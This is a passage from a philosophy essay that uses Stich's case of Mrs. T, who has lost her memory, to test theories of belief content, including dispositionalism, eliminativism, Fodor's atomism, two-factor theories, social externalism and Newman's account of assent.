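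Mrs. T isn't unsure either. She says as firmly as ever that McKinley was assassinated, but those words now describe what she believes less well than they once did. Schwitzgebel lists partial forgetting among the common patterns of in-between belief, and gives the example of an old telephone number that he gradually forgot until he needed a prompt to recall it. Mrs. T needs no prompt, but she has forgotten the related facts. She is more like the child who doesn't know who the Pilgrims were, except that she once did know. Schwitzgebel also denies that sincerely agreeing with a sentence is enough for belief, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't really understand. On his account, once we have described which dispositions Mrs. T has kept and which she has lost, there is no further question about what she really believes.

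Schwitzgebel uses the in-between cases against representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind. He argues that a representation seems to be either there or not there, whereas believing comes in degrees. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, identifies this as Schwitzgebel's primary argument for the dispositional account. Stich's theory avoids this argument. His Mrs. T has a stored state that is fully present to the end, but how well "the belief that McKinley was assassinated" describes that state is a matter of degree. So in-between cases count against representationalists who think that a stored sentence settles what a person believes, but not against those who, like Stich in 1983, think that the description also depends on much else.

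### Belief as a scientific notion

Schwitzgebel thinks that vagueness makes talk about belief flexible and therefore useful. In 1983 Stich granted that such talk was useful in everyday life but concluded that scientists should do without it. Aydede explains that, if Stich is right, ascriptions of belief are vague and depend on the context and on who is making them. Psychologists who relied on them would describe other creatures by how similar they are to the psychologists themselves, and would miss generalisations about young children, people from unfamiliar cultures, and animals.

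Stich illustrates the difficulty with a dog, Fido, who chases a squirrel down an alley and then barks at the foot of an oak tree. Anyone would say that Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree. But he would behave the same way towards a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and he has little grasp of the difference between animals and other things. Once someone points this out, people are less sure that he believes anything about a *squirrel*. If a psychologist proposed a law about what predators do when they believe their prey is up a tree, whether it covered Fido would depend on who had been talking about him and how.

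Defenders of belief could reply that sorting mental states by content gives nearly the same result as sorting them by their causes and effects, as Fodor maintained. Stich answers with one of Fodor's own examples. One computer program simulates the Six Day War, another simulates a game of chess, and the two happen to be identical once translated into machine code. Someone who knew every step the machine took still couldn't tell which of the two it was simulating. Stich thinks that a complete account of how a person's mental states interact would likewise leave open what those states are about, so he calls the gap between the two ways of sorting enormous.

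Stich later qualified his case against belief a good deal. His 1992 paper *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* separates two claims that make up *eliminativism*. The weaker is that beliefs will play no part in a mature science of behaviour. The stronger is that there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. Stich remarked that it was far from clear how to get from the weaker claim to the stronger.

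The usual argument for eliminativism, the view that beliefs don't exist, starts from the claim that everyday talk about the mind, or "folk psychology", is a badly mistaken theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that people use the term for several different things, some of which make no claims and so can't be mistaken. Even if folk psychology is a false theory, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. People who thought the stars were holes in the sky were wrong about the stars, but the stars still existed. As Stich recounts in *Replies to Critics*, the philosopher William Lycan noticed that eliminativists had tacitly assumed that a word refers to nothing if most of what people believe about the thing is false. On other theories of reference, that assumption is false. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics*, Stich responded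 in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) that no single account of reference is the correct one, so there is no correct answer to whether eliminativism is true.

Stich also retreated from the weaker claim. Replying to Egan (2009), who had invited him to clarify his position, he concedes that flourishing branches of psychology seem to use the ordinary notion of belief, such as research on biases in judgement and on how children, including children with autism, come to understand other minds. In 1983 he knew little of this work and assumed that all serious psychology would turn into theories about computation. He is puzzled that a science can do so well with such a vague notion. He suggests that psychologists may use beliefs as other scientists use simplified models, which can be helpful even if nobody has specified exactly how they resemble the real thing.

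Stich also allows that "content" may mean something else in parts of psychology. On Egan's account, researchers who model vision assign content to a state in the visual system according to what it tracks in the surroundings. Stich notes that Mrs. T's memory loss would make little or no difference to that content. A scientist modelling her eyesight would describe its states the same way before her illness and near the end of it, while everyone else changed their mind about what she believed.

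Finally, he doubts the similarity theory itself. He built it by inventing cases and considering what people would say about them, and he writes that his only evidence was his own intuitions and those of "a handful of colleagues and graduate students". He no longer trusts that method, because later surveys often found that people outside philosophy judge such cases differently.

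## Fodor's defence of beliefs that stand alone

In 1983 Stich thought that the content of a belief depends on the beliefs around it, and that scientists should therefore stop talking about beliefs. Jerry Fodor, who proposed the language of thought, agreed that the first claim would be a problem for a science of belief. But he was much more confident in the science than in the claim. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), his defence of everyday psychology, he therefore argued that a belief's content doesn't depend on the beliefs around it. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of the book, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quote Fodor's warning that the collapse of everyday psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

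Fodor thought that holism would ruin every psychological law. Such a law covers everyone in a certain state of mind. For example, people who believe that a bridge is unsafe, and who don't want to get hurt, usually stay off it. If holism meant that no two people ever shared this belief, the law would apply to one person at most, and nobody could use it to predict what the next person will do. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor also thought that holism leads to relativism, which he found deeply offensive. If what people mean by "assassination" depends on their whole outlook, two people with different outlooks who seem to disagree about an assassination may just be talking about different things.

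### Fodor's definition of holism

In the third chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor defines meaning holism as the view that *all* of a belief's *epistemic liaisons* determine its content. P is an epistemic liaison of Q, for a certain person at a certain time, if she takes the truth or falsity of P to be relevant to whether Q is true. Only her own view of what is relevant counts, even if she is wrong. In *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, a reply to the chapter, Senor (1992) says, for example, that he takes the report in the morning paper, but not the greenness of the grass, to be relevant to whether his basketball team won last night.

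This view is very demanding. Suppose that Mrs. T once knew that a jury had convicted Leon Czolgosz of McKinley's murder, and that early in her illness she forgot who Czolgosz was. She would no longer have considered facts about his trial relevant to whether McKinley was assassinated. On Fodor's definition, the content of her belief would have changed then, even though she could still have explained what an assassination is.

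If holism is true, different people hardly ever share a belief either. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with two people who both say that Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi. One of them thinks that the opinion of Robert J. Lurtsema, a radio presenter, is relevant to the question, and the other doesn't. Holism implies that they have different beliefs about Callas.

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor adds that if holism were true, people could not agree or disagree about anything, or remember what they used to believe. Even simple inferences would fail. When Mrs. T concludes that McKinley is buried in Ohio, she acquires a new belief about him, which according to the holist changes her concept of McKinley. The premises then no longer mean what they meant when she started.

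Why would anyone accept such a view? Fodor thinks that every argument for it has the same three steps:

1. Argue that at least some of a belief's epistemic liaisons help to determine its content.
2. Argue that there is no principled way of deciding which ones do, so either all of them do or none does.
3. Conclude that all of them do.

Fodor doubts that anyone can separate the essential connections from the rest, so he grants the second step and has to resist the first. Stich's case is in effect an argument for the first step, since Mrs. T's belief about McKinley seems to have disappeared along with her beliefs about death. Jones and colleagues note that Fodor quotes Stich at greater length than he quotes any other holist. Fodor claims only that the case against beliefs is not proven, which he calls a "Scotch verdict".

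### The causal account of concepts

In *Having Concepts*, Fodor holds that to have the concept of a dog is simply to be able to think about dogs "as such", whatever one knows about them. He complains that nearly all twentieth-century philosophers of mind had this the wrong way round, because they took having a concept to consist in knowing something or knowing how to do something. On their view, someone has the concept of a tree if she can tell trees from other things, or if she is prepared to infer that a woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable.

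The words "as such" matter. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone who thinks about Granny's favourite animals is in a sense thinking about dogs, but may not have the concept of a dog. Having that concept requires thinking of them *as dogs*.

Fodor still has to explain why a thought is about dogs rather than something else. He says it is about dogs because it has the right causal connection to them. Jackman recounts that Fodor and his frequent co-author Ernest Lepore call this kind of view "Old Testament" semantics, because it takes meaning to be a relation between a symbol and the world. Hilary Putnam discusses the details in his lecture *A Theory of Reference*. The word "cat" can't mean cat simply because cats cause people to use it, since foxes at dusk can also make people think "cat", and "cat" doesn't mean "cat or fox at dusk". Fodor replies that foxes have this effect only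 because cats do. If cats never made anyone think "cat", foxes wouldn't either, but cats would still make people think "cat" even if nobody ever mistook a fox for one. He calls this *asymmetric dependence*.

Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, describes atomism as the view that a person could have a belief with one content and no other beliefs. This is easier to imagine for a belief about cats than for one about assassinations. Nobody can recognise an assassination just by looking, because a killing counts as one only if the victim and the killer's motives are of the right kind. Finding that out requires many beliefs about politics and death. An atomist can accept this, because a thinker may need those beliefs to connect her to assassinations, as an astronomer needs a telescope to see Neptune, without their being part of what she thinks. A bodyguard and a newspaper reader could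 have the same concept of assassination even if they would find out about one in very different ways.

### How the account applies to Mrs. T

An atomist can give either of two answers about Mrs. T, depending on whether something still connects her thought to assassinations.

In the first case, the connection is gone. If someone described a man who shot a president because he hated the government, she would not think "assassination", since she no longer knows what shooting a person does to him. She has then lost the concept, so she can't believe that McKinley was assassinated. The atomist can agree with the people Stich asked. Her beliefs about death mattered because they maintained the connection, which broke when she lost them, but this doesn't imply that they were part of the content of her belief about McKinley. The same answer works for Paul, who has a sentence about "negentropy flowers"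 in his head but nothing to connect it with what the future scientists are talking about.

The connection might also survive. Mrs. T could presumably repeat it later if a nurse told her that somebody had assassinated another president, so real assassinations could still affect her thoughts through other people's reports. Stich also stipulates that her mental sentence keeps its causal potential, which suggests that some of the old connection remains. In that case she has the concept and still believes that McKinley was assassinated, though she could hardly use this true belief for anything. Nearly everyone Stich asked would then be wrong, because they confused thinking about assassinations with knowing about them.

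The second answer has a difficulty with "as such". Mrs. T may be thinking of an assassination only as whatever happened to McKinley, like the person who thinks about Granny's favourite animals. It isn't obvious what in her mind would make hers a thought about assassination as such, because she has lost the knowledge that one would normally point to, and Fodor doesn't allow that knowledge to count anyway.

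The first answer seems more natural for the woman in the conversation, but it also has a problem. Her memory faded gradually, so the connection presumably did too. Early on, she might have failed to recognise only a few unusual assassinations, and later she failed to recognise ordinary ones. The atomist therefore has to say how weak the connection can get before she loses the concept. Stich faced a very similar question about her beliefs, but he could reply that there is no exact point. If Fodor says the same, some people will have the concept of assassination only to some degree, which is the kind of answer he wanted to avoid.

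### Some other beliefs, but none in particular

Many people find it obvious that nobody could have just one belief. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and Lepore argue that holism doesn't follow, because the claim can mean two things.

Perhaps nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without having some other beliefs, even though no particular belief is required. Similarly, a tango dancer needs a partner, but not any particular person. One person might know about the shooting in Buffalo, and another might know only that Theodore Roosevelt became president because McKinley died. The stronger claim is that everyone who believes McKinley was assassinated must also have certain other beliefs, such as that assassinated people die.

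The three-step argument works only with the stronger claim. The second step is to ask why some connections should count and not others, which requires a list of connections to start from. If any large enough collection of beliefs will do, there is no such list to extend. The distinction matters because Fodor and Lepore see little room for a moderate view once particular connections count. According to Yen's *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, they argue that anyone who lets a meaning depend even partly on connections to other expressions inevitably ends up a holist.

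Davidson's example of the loaded gun seems to support only the weaker claim, since he gives no fixed list of the beliefs required.

Mrs. T's case is different. Near the end she still believes that something happened to McKinley, that she used to know more about it, and that someone is asking her questions. If a few other beliefs of any kind were enough, she would count as believing that McKinley was assassinated. People don't seem to be counting her other beliefs when they deny that she believes this, so requiring a larger number doesn't seem to explain their verdict. Stich explains it by what she has forgotten about assassination and death in particular. If the verdict is right, and the atomist can't explain it by a broken connection, it supports the stronger claim for at least one belief. As Aydede pointed out, it doesn't show that the rest of her network matters too.

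### The straw man charge

Jones and colleagues reply that Fodor's holist is a straw man. They can't think of anyone who has explicitly held that a single difference in epistemic liaisons changes a belief's content. Stich certainly hadn't. He had claimed, following Davidson, that two beliefs have the same content only if the beliefs around them are *similar*. On this view, the two people who disagree about Lurtsema can both believe that Callas was better.

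Fodor had considered a compromise of this kind, on which people can more or less share a belief, and called it "yucky". He meant that what they believe is roughly the same, however confident they are of it. He objected that if some people only approximately believe that Callas was better, somebody has to count as believing it fully, and holism gives no way of choosing between the person who trusts Lurtsema and the person who doesn't. Jones and colleagues agree that choosing would be absurd, but nobody has to choose if a small difference doesn't change the content.

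They compare believing something with being an echidna, a spiny mammal that lays eggs. The further back one traces an echidna's ancestors, the less they resemble echidnas, and there is no good reason to say that one animal in the series was an echidna and its parent wasn't. Biologists still make useful generalisations about echidnas. In the same way, psychologists could generalise about people who believe that McKinley was assassinated, even if nobody can say when Mrs. T stopped being one of them.

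This is a good answer to Fodor's worry about borderline cases, but he has another objection. In *Having Concepts* he denies that similarity of concepts can replace identity, and cites his work with Lepore. They argue, roughly, that two things can be similar only if they have something identical in common. Biologists can measure how similar an echidna is to its ancestor because some stretches of DNA are exactly the same in both. To measure how similar two people's networks of belief are, one would apparently have to count the beliefs in both, but there are none to count if people never have exactly the same belief.

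Stich could avoid this problem. On his 1983 theory, beliefs can also be similar in what they refer to and in their patterns of cause and effect, and neither comparison requires two people to share a belief already. He could start with these similarities and use them to compare the networks. But his answer would then depend heavily on what the words in people's heads refer to, and Fodor was trying to supply a theory of reference.

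Senor offers another way to save psychological laws, one he thinks would work even if no two people ever had beliefs with the same content. Many laws aren't about any particular belief. For example, if someone wants P, and believes that she won't get P unless Q, then other things being equal she will try to bring about Q. This law applies both to someone who wants ice cream and to someone who wants cake, even if they have no desires or beliefs in common. Senor also cites research on *belief perseverance*, which found that people often go on believing a theory, whatever it is about, after learning that the evidence for it was false.

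The law about wanting P seems safe, but belief perseverance is a surprising example for Senor to use. A person who perseveres in a belief has the *same* belief before and after the evidence is discredited. If every epistemic liaison affects a belief's content, then learning that the evidence was false changes that content, and strictly speaking nobody perseveres in a belief. So the example works for the moderate holism of Jones and colleagues, but not for the extreme version that Senor was trying to accommodate. Psychologists may also need laws about particular contents, such as Aydede's example that people who come to believe that something is a cow typically come to believe that it is an animal.

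### Two-factor theories

Fodor thinks the best case for the first step of the holist's argument comes from theories on which the meaning of a thought is its inferential role, the pattern of inferences that lead to and from it. These theories are attractive because causal connections alone seem too coarse to distinguish some thoughts. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, but Jocasta was his mother. Both thoughts connect him to the same woman, and the part each plays in his thinking distinguishes them.

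Inferential role can't be the whole of meaning either. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes the same as H2O. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth make the same inferences with the word "water", but she is thinking about H2O and her double about XYZ. Many philosophers have therefore adopted a *two-factor theory*, on which inferential role and causal connections to the world together determine content.

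Fodor objects that nothing guarantees that the two factors, a thought's causal connections and its inferential role, give it the same meaning. The double's thought "water is wet" is about XYZ, so it is true if XYZ is wet. But it has the same inferential role as the thought on Earth. If inferential role settles which proposition a thought expresses, the double's thought must also express the proposition that *water* is wet, and XYZ isn't water. In principle, a thought could get the meaning "dogs are animals" from its causal connections and the meaning "grass is purple" from its inferential role.

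Senor replies that Fodor has misdescribed the theory. The objection assumes that each factor supplies a complete proposition by itself. The theory would then be hopeless, because the two propositions would either conflict or be the same, and if they were the same, one factor would be redundant. But nobody Senor discusses holds this view. Block says that the two factors are only aspects of meaning, and Senor takes him to mean that neither fixes a proposition alone. Colin McGinn treats content as an ordered pair. One member gives the conditions under which the thought is true, and the other gives its role in thinking. Only the first supplies truth conditions, so there is no second set for them to conflict with.

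Jones and colleagues propose a different repair. "It is raining today" has one meaning that yields different propositions on different days. Similarly, the inferential role of "water is wet" could yield a proposition about H2O on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth. Fodor himself had used a rule of this kind in the previous chapter of *Psychosemantics* to say what a person on Earth and their Twin Earth double have in common. Jones and colleagues find the repair so obvious that they wonder whether they have missed something.

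So Fodor's objection doesn't seem to refute two-factor theories, which offer a fairly natural description of Mrs. T. "McKinley" and "assassinated" may still refer to the president and to assassinations, in which case her thought is true under the same conditions as it was in 1901. But she now draws hardly any conclusions from it. On McGinn's version, only one member of the pair has changed, so she no longer has quite the belief she once had.

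This result depends on what counts as inferential role. If the role includes only the inferences she can draw with the beliefs she has left, it has changed. If it includes those she would draw with her memories restored, then on Stich's stipulations it hasn't changed, and a two-factor theory, like the narrow causal theory, implies that she still believes that McKinley was assassinated.

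## Believing with words one only partly understands

On a two-factor theory, Mrs. T's thought may still be about assassinations even though she infers hardly anything from it. She seems unable to maintain that connection alone, so it may depend on other people. The questioner, journalists and historians all know what an assassination is, and she is using their word.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines *social externalism* as the view that the contents of people's beliefs and other attitudes depend essentially on the norms of their social environment. If this view is right, someone can believe a proposition while understanding it poorly, because her community determines what her words mean.

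### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) argues that people can acquire a word without learning to recognise what it applies to. They can rely on others in the community who do recognise it, which Putnam calls the division of linguistic labour. His best-known example, which deRosset quotes, is that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. By "concept" he means roughly what he has in mind when he uses the word. Yet his word "elm" refers to elms and his word "beech" refers to beeches, so what he has in mind can't determine which trees each word refers to.

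So far this is a claim about words. Suppose Putnam reads that the elms are dying, and repeats it. Andrés Balsera (2013), in *Atribuciones psicológicas, competencia y posesión conceptual desde el externismo psicológico*, explains that externalists think Putnam also believes it, even if all he could tell you about elms or beeches is that they are deciduous. This is because he relies on other speakers to know what counts as an elm. Denying that he has this belief is awkward, because if his beliefs didn't distinguish the two trees, he would contradict himself whenever he said that the elms were dying and the beeches were healthy.

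The American philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) begins his argument about belief in *Individualism and the mental* with a man who has had arthritis for years. The man believes many ordinary things about it, for example that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up his belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

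In the second stage, Burge changes only the community. The man has the same body, aches and history of hearing and saying the word, but the doctors and dictionaries around him use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the third stage, Burge claims that this second man doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, because his word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis and he has no other word that does. So the two men are alike inside but have different beliefs, and the difference comes from their communities.

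The first stage, the claim that someone can have beliefs about arthritis while being wrong about what it is, matters most for Mrs. T. The evidence is how the man responds to being corrected. He could have replied that he was using the word in his own sense, in which arthritis can occur in the thigh. Instead he accepts that he was wrong about his illness, which is easiest to understand if his belief was about arthritis all along. The later stages explain that this is possible because the community supplies the understanding he lacks.

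Most philosophers now accept some version of this view. "We're all externalists now," Sarah Sawyer says in the New Statesman (2025). But Burge's patient knows a great deal about arthritis, and even Putnam knows that an elm is a tree, so neither case shows how little a speaker could know and still have the belief.

### What the speaker has to contribute

Deference means relying on other speakers to settle what one's own word means. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, describes several possible requirements for it, some more demanding than others. It may be enough to belong to a community and not insist stubbornly on a deviant use. Alternatively, one may have to intend to mean whatever the experts mean, or tend to change one's use on noticing that it differs from theirs, as Burge's patient does.

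Deference can hardly be the only requirement. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* objects that if willingness to follow correct usage were enough, a speaker's mistakes would make no difference to the content of her beliefs. Burge himself recognises a limit in the case of a man who thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink and says he has been having orangutans for breakfast. It would be misleading to report that this man believes he has been drinking orangutans.

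In later work, as Andrés Balsera recounts, Burge describes a *minimal competence*. The speaker must be able to give some rationale for how she uses the word, and must conform to other people's practice, but she needn't be able to explain what the word means. Andrés Balsera finds this somewhat circular, because Burge identifies the necessary understanding as whatever we presuppose when we ascribe such thoughts to people, and the question about Mrs. T is whether she understands enough for us to ascribe one to her.

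*Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* (Abath 2020) quotes a test from the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke that is easier to apply. On this test, someone counts as having a belief about red if they sincerely assert a sentence containing the word "red", know roughly what kind of thing it refers to (for instance, that it is a colour word), and defer to other speakers.

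Mrs. T is certainly sincere. She also seems to intend to defer to people who know more, since people say "I used to know all that" when they think there is a right answer and they no longer have it. But she offers no account of assassination for anyone to correct. The doctor could correct his patient in one sentence because the patient knew what joints were. Telling Mrs. T that an assassination is a killing with a political motive would not correct her in the same way, because she would not know what killing is.

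The condition about kinds is harder for her to meet. She says "he was assassinated" when someone asks what happened to McKinley, so she apparently knows that the word stands for something that can happen to a person. But that is much vaguer than knowing that "red" is a colour word. The equivalent would be knowing that assassination is a way of dying, which she has forgotten. Peacocke presents his conditions as sufficient, so failing one of them doesn't prove that she lacks the belief, but it does mean that his conditions can't be used to show that she has it.

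The orangutan case doesn't settle the matter either. We refuse to take that man literally because we can describe his belief much better by saying that he has been drinking juice. We have no such alternative for Mrs. T. Andrés Balsera endorses a rule of Nordby's that we shouldn't take speakers literally if some other word fully captures what they understand by theirs, or if the word is only an empty sound to them. The word "assassinated" is nearly, but not quite, an empty sound to Mrs. T.

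### Whether memory preserved the belief

Mrs. T has a stronger claim to believing what she says than Paul or Stich's eight-year-old son, because she once understood her sentence as well as anyone. If memory preserves beliefs, it may have preserved hers.

The traditional picture of memory encourages this thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, philosophers have often compared memory to a storehouse, whose contents may degrade or become hard to reach but otherwise don't change. In an example from Greenberg that fits this picture, someone masters a sophisticated concept, perhaps at school, and then forgets so much that she grasps it only incompletely. She doesn't realise this, so she doesn't defer to anybody. Greenberg thinks she may still have thoughts involving the concept.

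His example gives only limited support to the claim that Mrs. T still has her belief, because the former pupil still partly grasps the concept, while Mrs. T barely does. The storehouse picture also allows for decay, so she may have lost the belief even if her mental sentence survived intact.

Having once understood a sentence doesn't seem to be enough for believing what it says. Suppose a man spoke Welsh until he was four and has since forgotten all of it except one sentence, which says that the dog bit his grandfather. He understood the sentence when he learned it, and he remembers that it is true. Few people would say on this basis that he still believes that the dog bit his grandfather.

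Unlike this man, Mrs. T can still use her sentence to answer questions. But he knows what dogs and biting are, so a translation would restore his belief at once, while she would first have to relearn what death is.

### Concepts that nobody fully grasps

Greenberg thinks that philosophers rely on deference too much. He points out that we often credit people with thoughts they only half understand, even when they aren't deferring to anyone. For example, a student puzzling over conflicting duties may come to think that a promise creates only a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations can outweigh, without ever having heard the term. We may also find it natural to say that a judge was thinking about opportunity costs long before judges encountered economics.

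*Thoughts Without Masters* (Greenberg 2010) makes the stronger claim that people can have attitudes involving concepts that *nobody* fully grasps. Greenberg's earlier paper gives the example of Newton, who developed the calculus and had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series. But Newton was confused when he tried to explain what a limit was, and arguably nobody else at the time fully understood it either, so he had no experts to defer to. If he nevertheless believed that a certain series had a certain limit, then a person can have a belief even if nobody has mastered the concepts in it.

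One could reply that Newton had a hazier concept of his own. Greenberg suspects that philosophers say such things mainly to protect their theories, which require mastery of a concept but make an exception for people who defer to those who have mastered it. He argues that the exception doesn't fit the theories. Suppose Ann can't recognise jazz but is willing to accept Ben's corrections. Ben is often absent, sometimes keeps quiet and is occasionally wrong, so her willingness doesn't give her his ability to tell jazz from other music. Greenberg makes the same objection to Fodor's suggestion that experts are instruments connecting our thoughts to things.

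He tentatively proposes that a thought involves a concept when the thinker is *responsible* to the standards for that concept, whether or not she can meet them. A thinker can become responsible to a standard by, for example, deferring to experts, making a promise or joining in an activity. This proposal fits Mrs. T fairly well, since she seems to accept that there is something she ought to be able to say about assassination.

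But Greenberg allows that a person may also need some tendency in the right direction. A person may be subject to the rules of chess without being disposed to obey them, but perhaps not if they move the pieces at random. Mrs. T applies "assassinated" correctly to one man but draws none of the conclusions that would distinguish it from "elected", so it is hard to say whether she has enough of the tendency Greenberg describes.

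### The objection that the speaker has a different concept

Some philosophers think that Burge misdescribes his patient. On their view, the man's belief involves a concept of his own, which applies to conditions in the thigh as well as the joints, so his belief may be true and is not a false belief about arthritis. Kent Bach, whom Abath quotes, can't see what it would be to think with a concept one incompletely understands, because he can't see what understanding a concept is beyond having it.

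Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, sets out an argument for this view in detail, though he rejects it. Alf is a teenager who says that his Uncle Bob had arthritis, with no idea that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Later he goes to medical school and mistakenly decides that "arthritis" is ambiguous, like "bank". He now says "Uncle Bob had arthritis", thinking of what he heard as a child, and also "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis", thinking of the condition in his textbooks. The argument runs as follows:

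1. Alf is confused but not irrational, so he must be expressing two different concepts with the word "arthritis".
2. The concept he uses when he thinks about his textbooks is the concept of arthritis.
3. The concept he uses when he remembers Uncle Bob is the one he had as a teenager.
4. So as a teenager he lacked the concept of arthritis, and did not believe that Uncle Bob had it.

The argument works even if Alf never goes to medical school, because it requires only that he could have become confused in this way. The same is true of almost anyone who uses the word without knowing the definition.

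Frances replies that the argument would prove far too much. He could use his physics degrees to persuade someone who knows little chemistry that there are two substances called "gold", the yellow metal in wedding rings and an element that is almost white when pure. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone before modern chemistry believed anything about gold.

He thinks the argument goes wrong by using "concept" in more than one sense. Alf has two *conceptions* of arthritis, one from childhood and one from medical school, but both are of the same condition, and they make the same contribution to whether his beliefs are true. Alf can't discover this just by examining his own thoughts, so he can contradict himself without being irrational. Burge later drew a similar distinction between a concept and a person's conception of it.

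This seems a good defence of Alf, who knew as a teenager that arthritis was painful and that people had it in their hands. It shows that a poor conception can go with the right content, but it leaves open how poor the conception can be. Abath's answer to Bach gives a clearer result for Mrs. T. Abath holds that having the concept of arthritis is knowing what arthritis is, and that people can know this in part, as Burge's patient does. Mrs. T, however, doesn't seem to know even in part what an assassination is.

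### From arthritis to an unknown language

Burge's second stage suggests comparing these speakers by keeping each one unchanged and asking what else her community could have meant by the word without her being able to tell.

| Speaker | What the speaker knows | What else the words could have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Burge's patient | A great deal about arthritis, with one mistake | A somewhat wider group of ailments |
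| Putnam, on elms | That elms are deciduous trees | Beeches, or many other trees |
| A reader who repeats that there are six types of quark | That quarks are something physicists study | Almost anything in physics |
| Mrs. T | That McKinley's assassination is something that happened to him | Almost anything that can happen to a person |
| A tourist who repeats a Hungarian sentence | That her host says it is true | Anything at all |

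When a speaker's own understanding leaves several meanings open, the community's usage determines which one applies. The patient's understanding leaves little for usage to determine, and Putnam's example shows that usage can determine which species of tree a speaker means. The tourist understands none of her sentence, so usage would have to determine all of its meaning. Suppose the sentence means that the post office closes at four. She trusts her host and intends to mean whatever Hungarians mean by it, but she will still set off for the post office at five. If deference were enough for belief, she could acquire beliefs about any subject by memorising sounds.

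A social externalist therefore has to deny that the tourist has the belief, and has a good reason to. For all she knows, the words could mean anything, so a belief about the post office would be her host's, not hers. The reader probably does believe that there are six types of quark, though he could add little to a conversation about them, because he knows what kind of thing the word refers to and can rely on physicists for the rest.

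Mrs. T comes between these two. No sharp line separates them, since one can know more or less exactly what kind of thing a word stands for. But if Peacocke's example of the colour word is a guide, "something that can happen to a person" is too vague to count as knowing what kind of event an assassination is. An externalist can then credit Burge's patient and Putnam with their beliefs but deny that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated, because she no longer knows what kind of event that is. Anyone who grants her the belief has to explain why her past understanding still counts when the Welsh speaker's doesn't. The tourist does believe that her sentence is true, and perhaps Mrs. T believes only that hers is true.

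## Accepting that a sentence is true without believing what it says

*Metalinguistic acceptance* is holding that a sentence is true without believing the proposition it expresses, as the tourist does. Perhaps Mrs. T does the same.

People who accept a sentence as true normally believe what it says. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, discuss the principle of disquotation, according to which anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Mrs. T is sincere, and reflective enough to notice how much she has forgotten. But she is hardly competent with the word "assassinated", so we can't use the principle to infer from her words that she has a belief about an assassination.

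Moya and Grimaltos think that the principle can mislead even when the speaker understands every word. A librarian sees a man with a bad reputation carrying off two books, and tells a colleague that someone has stolen two books. He thinks so only because he suspects this man. If he learned that the man had borrowed them, he would drop the idea of a theft and not look for another thief. They conclude that he doesn't properly believe that someone has stolen two books. That seems too strict, since most people would say that he believes it for a reason that may turn out to be bad. Mrs. T is a better case for separating acceptance from belief, because she can't say what would make her sentence true.

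### Newman's child and the lucerne

The English theologian John Henry Newman drew the distinction in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870), where he wanted to show that people can believe religious doctrines they don't fully understand. In its second chapter, *Assent considered as Apprehensive*, a child asks what lucerne (a fodder plant) is and is told, "Lucern is medicago sativa, of the class Diadelphia and order Decandria". Newman thinks that if the child dutifully repeats this, he is talking like a parrot and doesn't assent to anything. But if someone tells him that lucerne is food for cattle and shows him cows grazing in a meadow, he can assent to that as genuinely as a farmer could.

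The difference lies in the predicate, the part of the sentence that gives information about its subject. The child can learn about lucerne from "food for cattle" only if he understands that phrase. He doesn't need to know anything else about lucerne, since the purpose of the sentence is to inform him about it.

The child can still assent to "That lucern is medicago sativa is true", because he understands the predicate, "true", and the botanical terms that baffle him are all in the subject. Similarly, a mother might teach him a line of Shakespeare and tell him that it has a beautiful meaning he is too young to understand. He can take her word that the line is true, though he can't yet assent to the line itself. Newman adds that the child also assents to his mother's truthfulness, more strongly than to anything she tells him about plants, because his trust in her is closely connected with his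 love for her.

If Newman is right, Mrs. T could have forgotten everything about McKinley and still assented to "McKinley was assassinated", as long as she knew what an assassination was. The child assents to "Lucern is food for cattle" in the same way, without knowing what lucern is. But Mrs. T has forgotten what the predicate means, so she can assent only to the claim that the sentence is true.

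The preacher John Nelson Darby, in *Remarks on an "Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent"*, wrote that he had never read anything "more childishly fallacious" than the claim that one needn't apprehend a proposition's subject. He held that propositions like the one about lucerne relate to something already known. His objection makes little difference to Mrs. T, who would fail Newman's requirement anyway. If anything, it counts further against her, because by the end she has to ask who McKinley is.

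Mrs. T differs from the child in whose word she takes. He relies on his mother. Nobody has recently assured Mrs. T that her sentence is true, but she remembers having known it, so in effect she takes the word of her younger self.

### Sperber's beliefs inside beliefs

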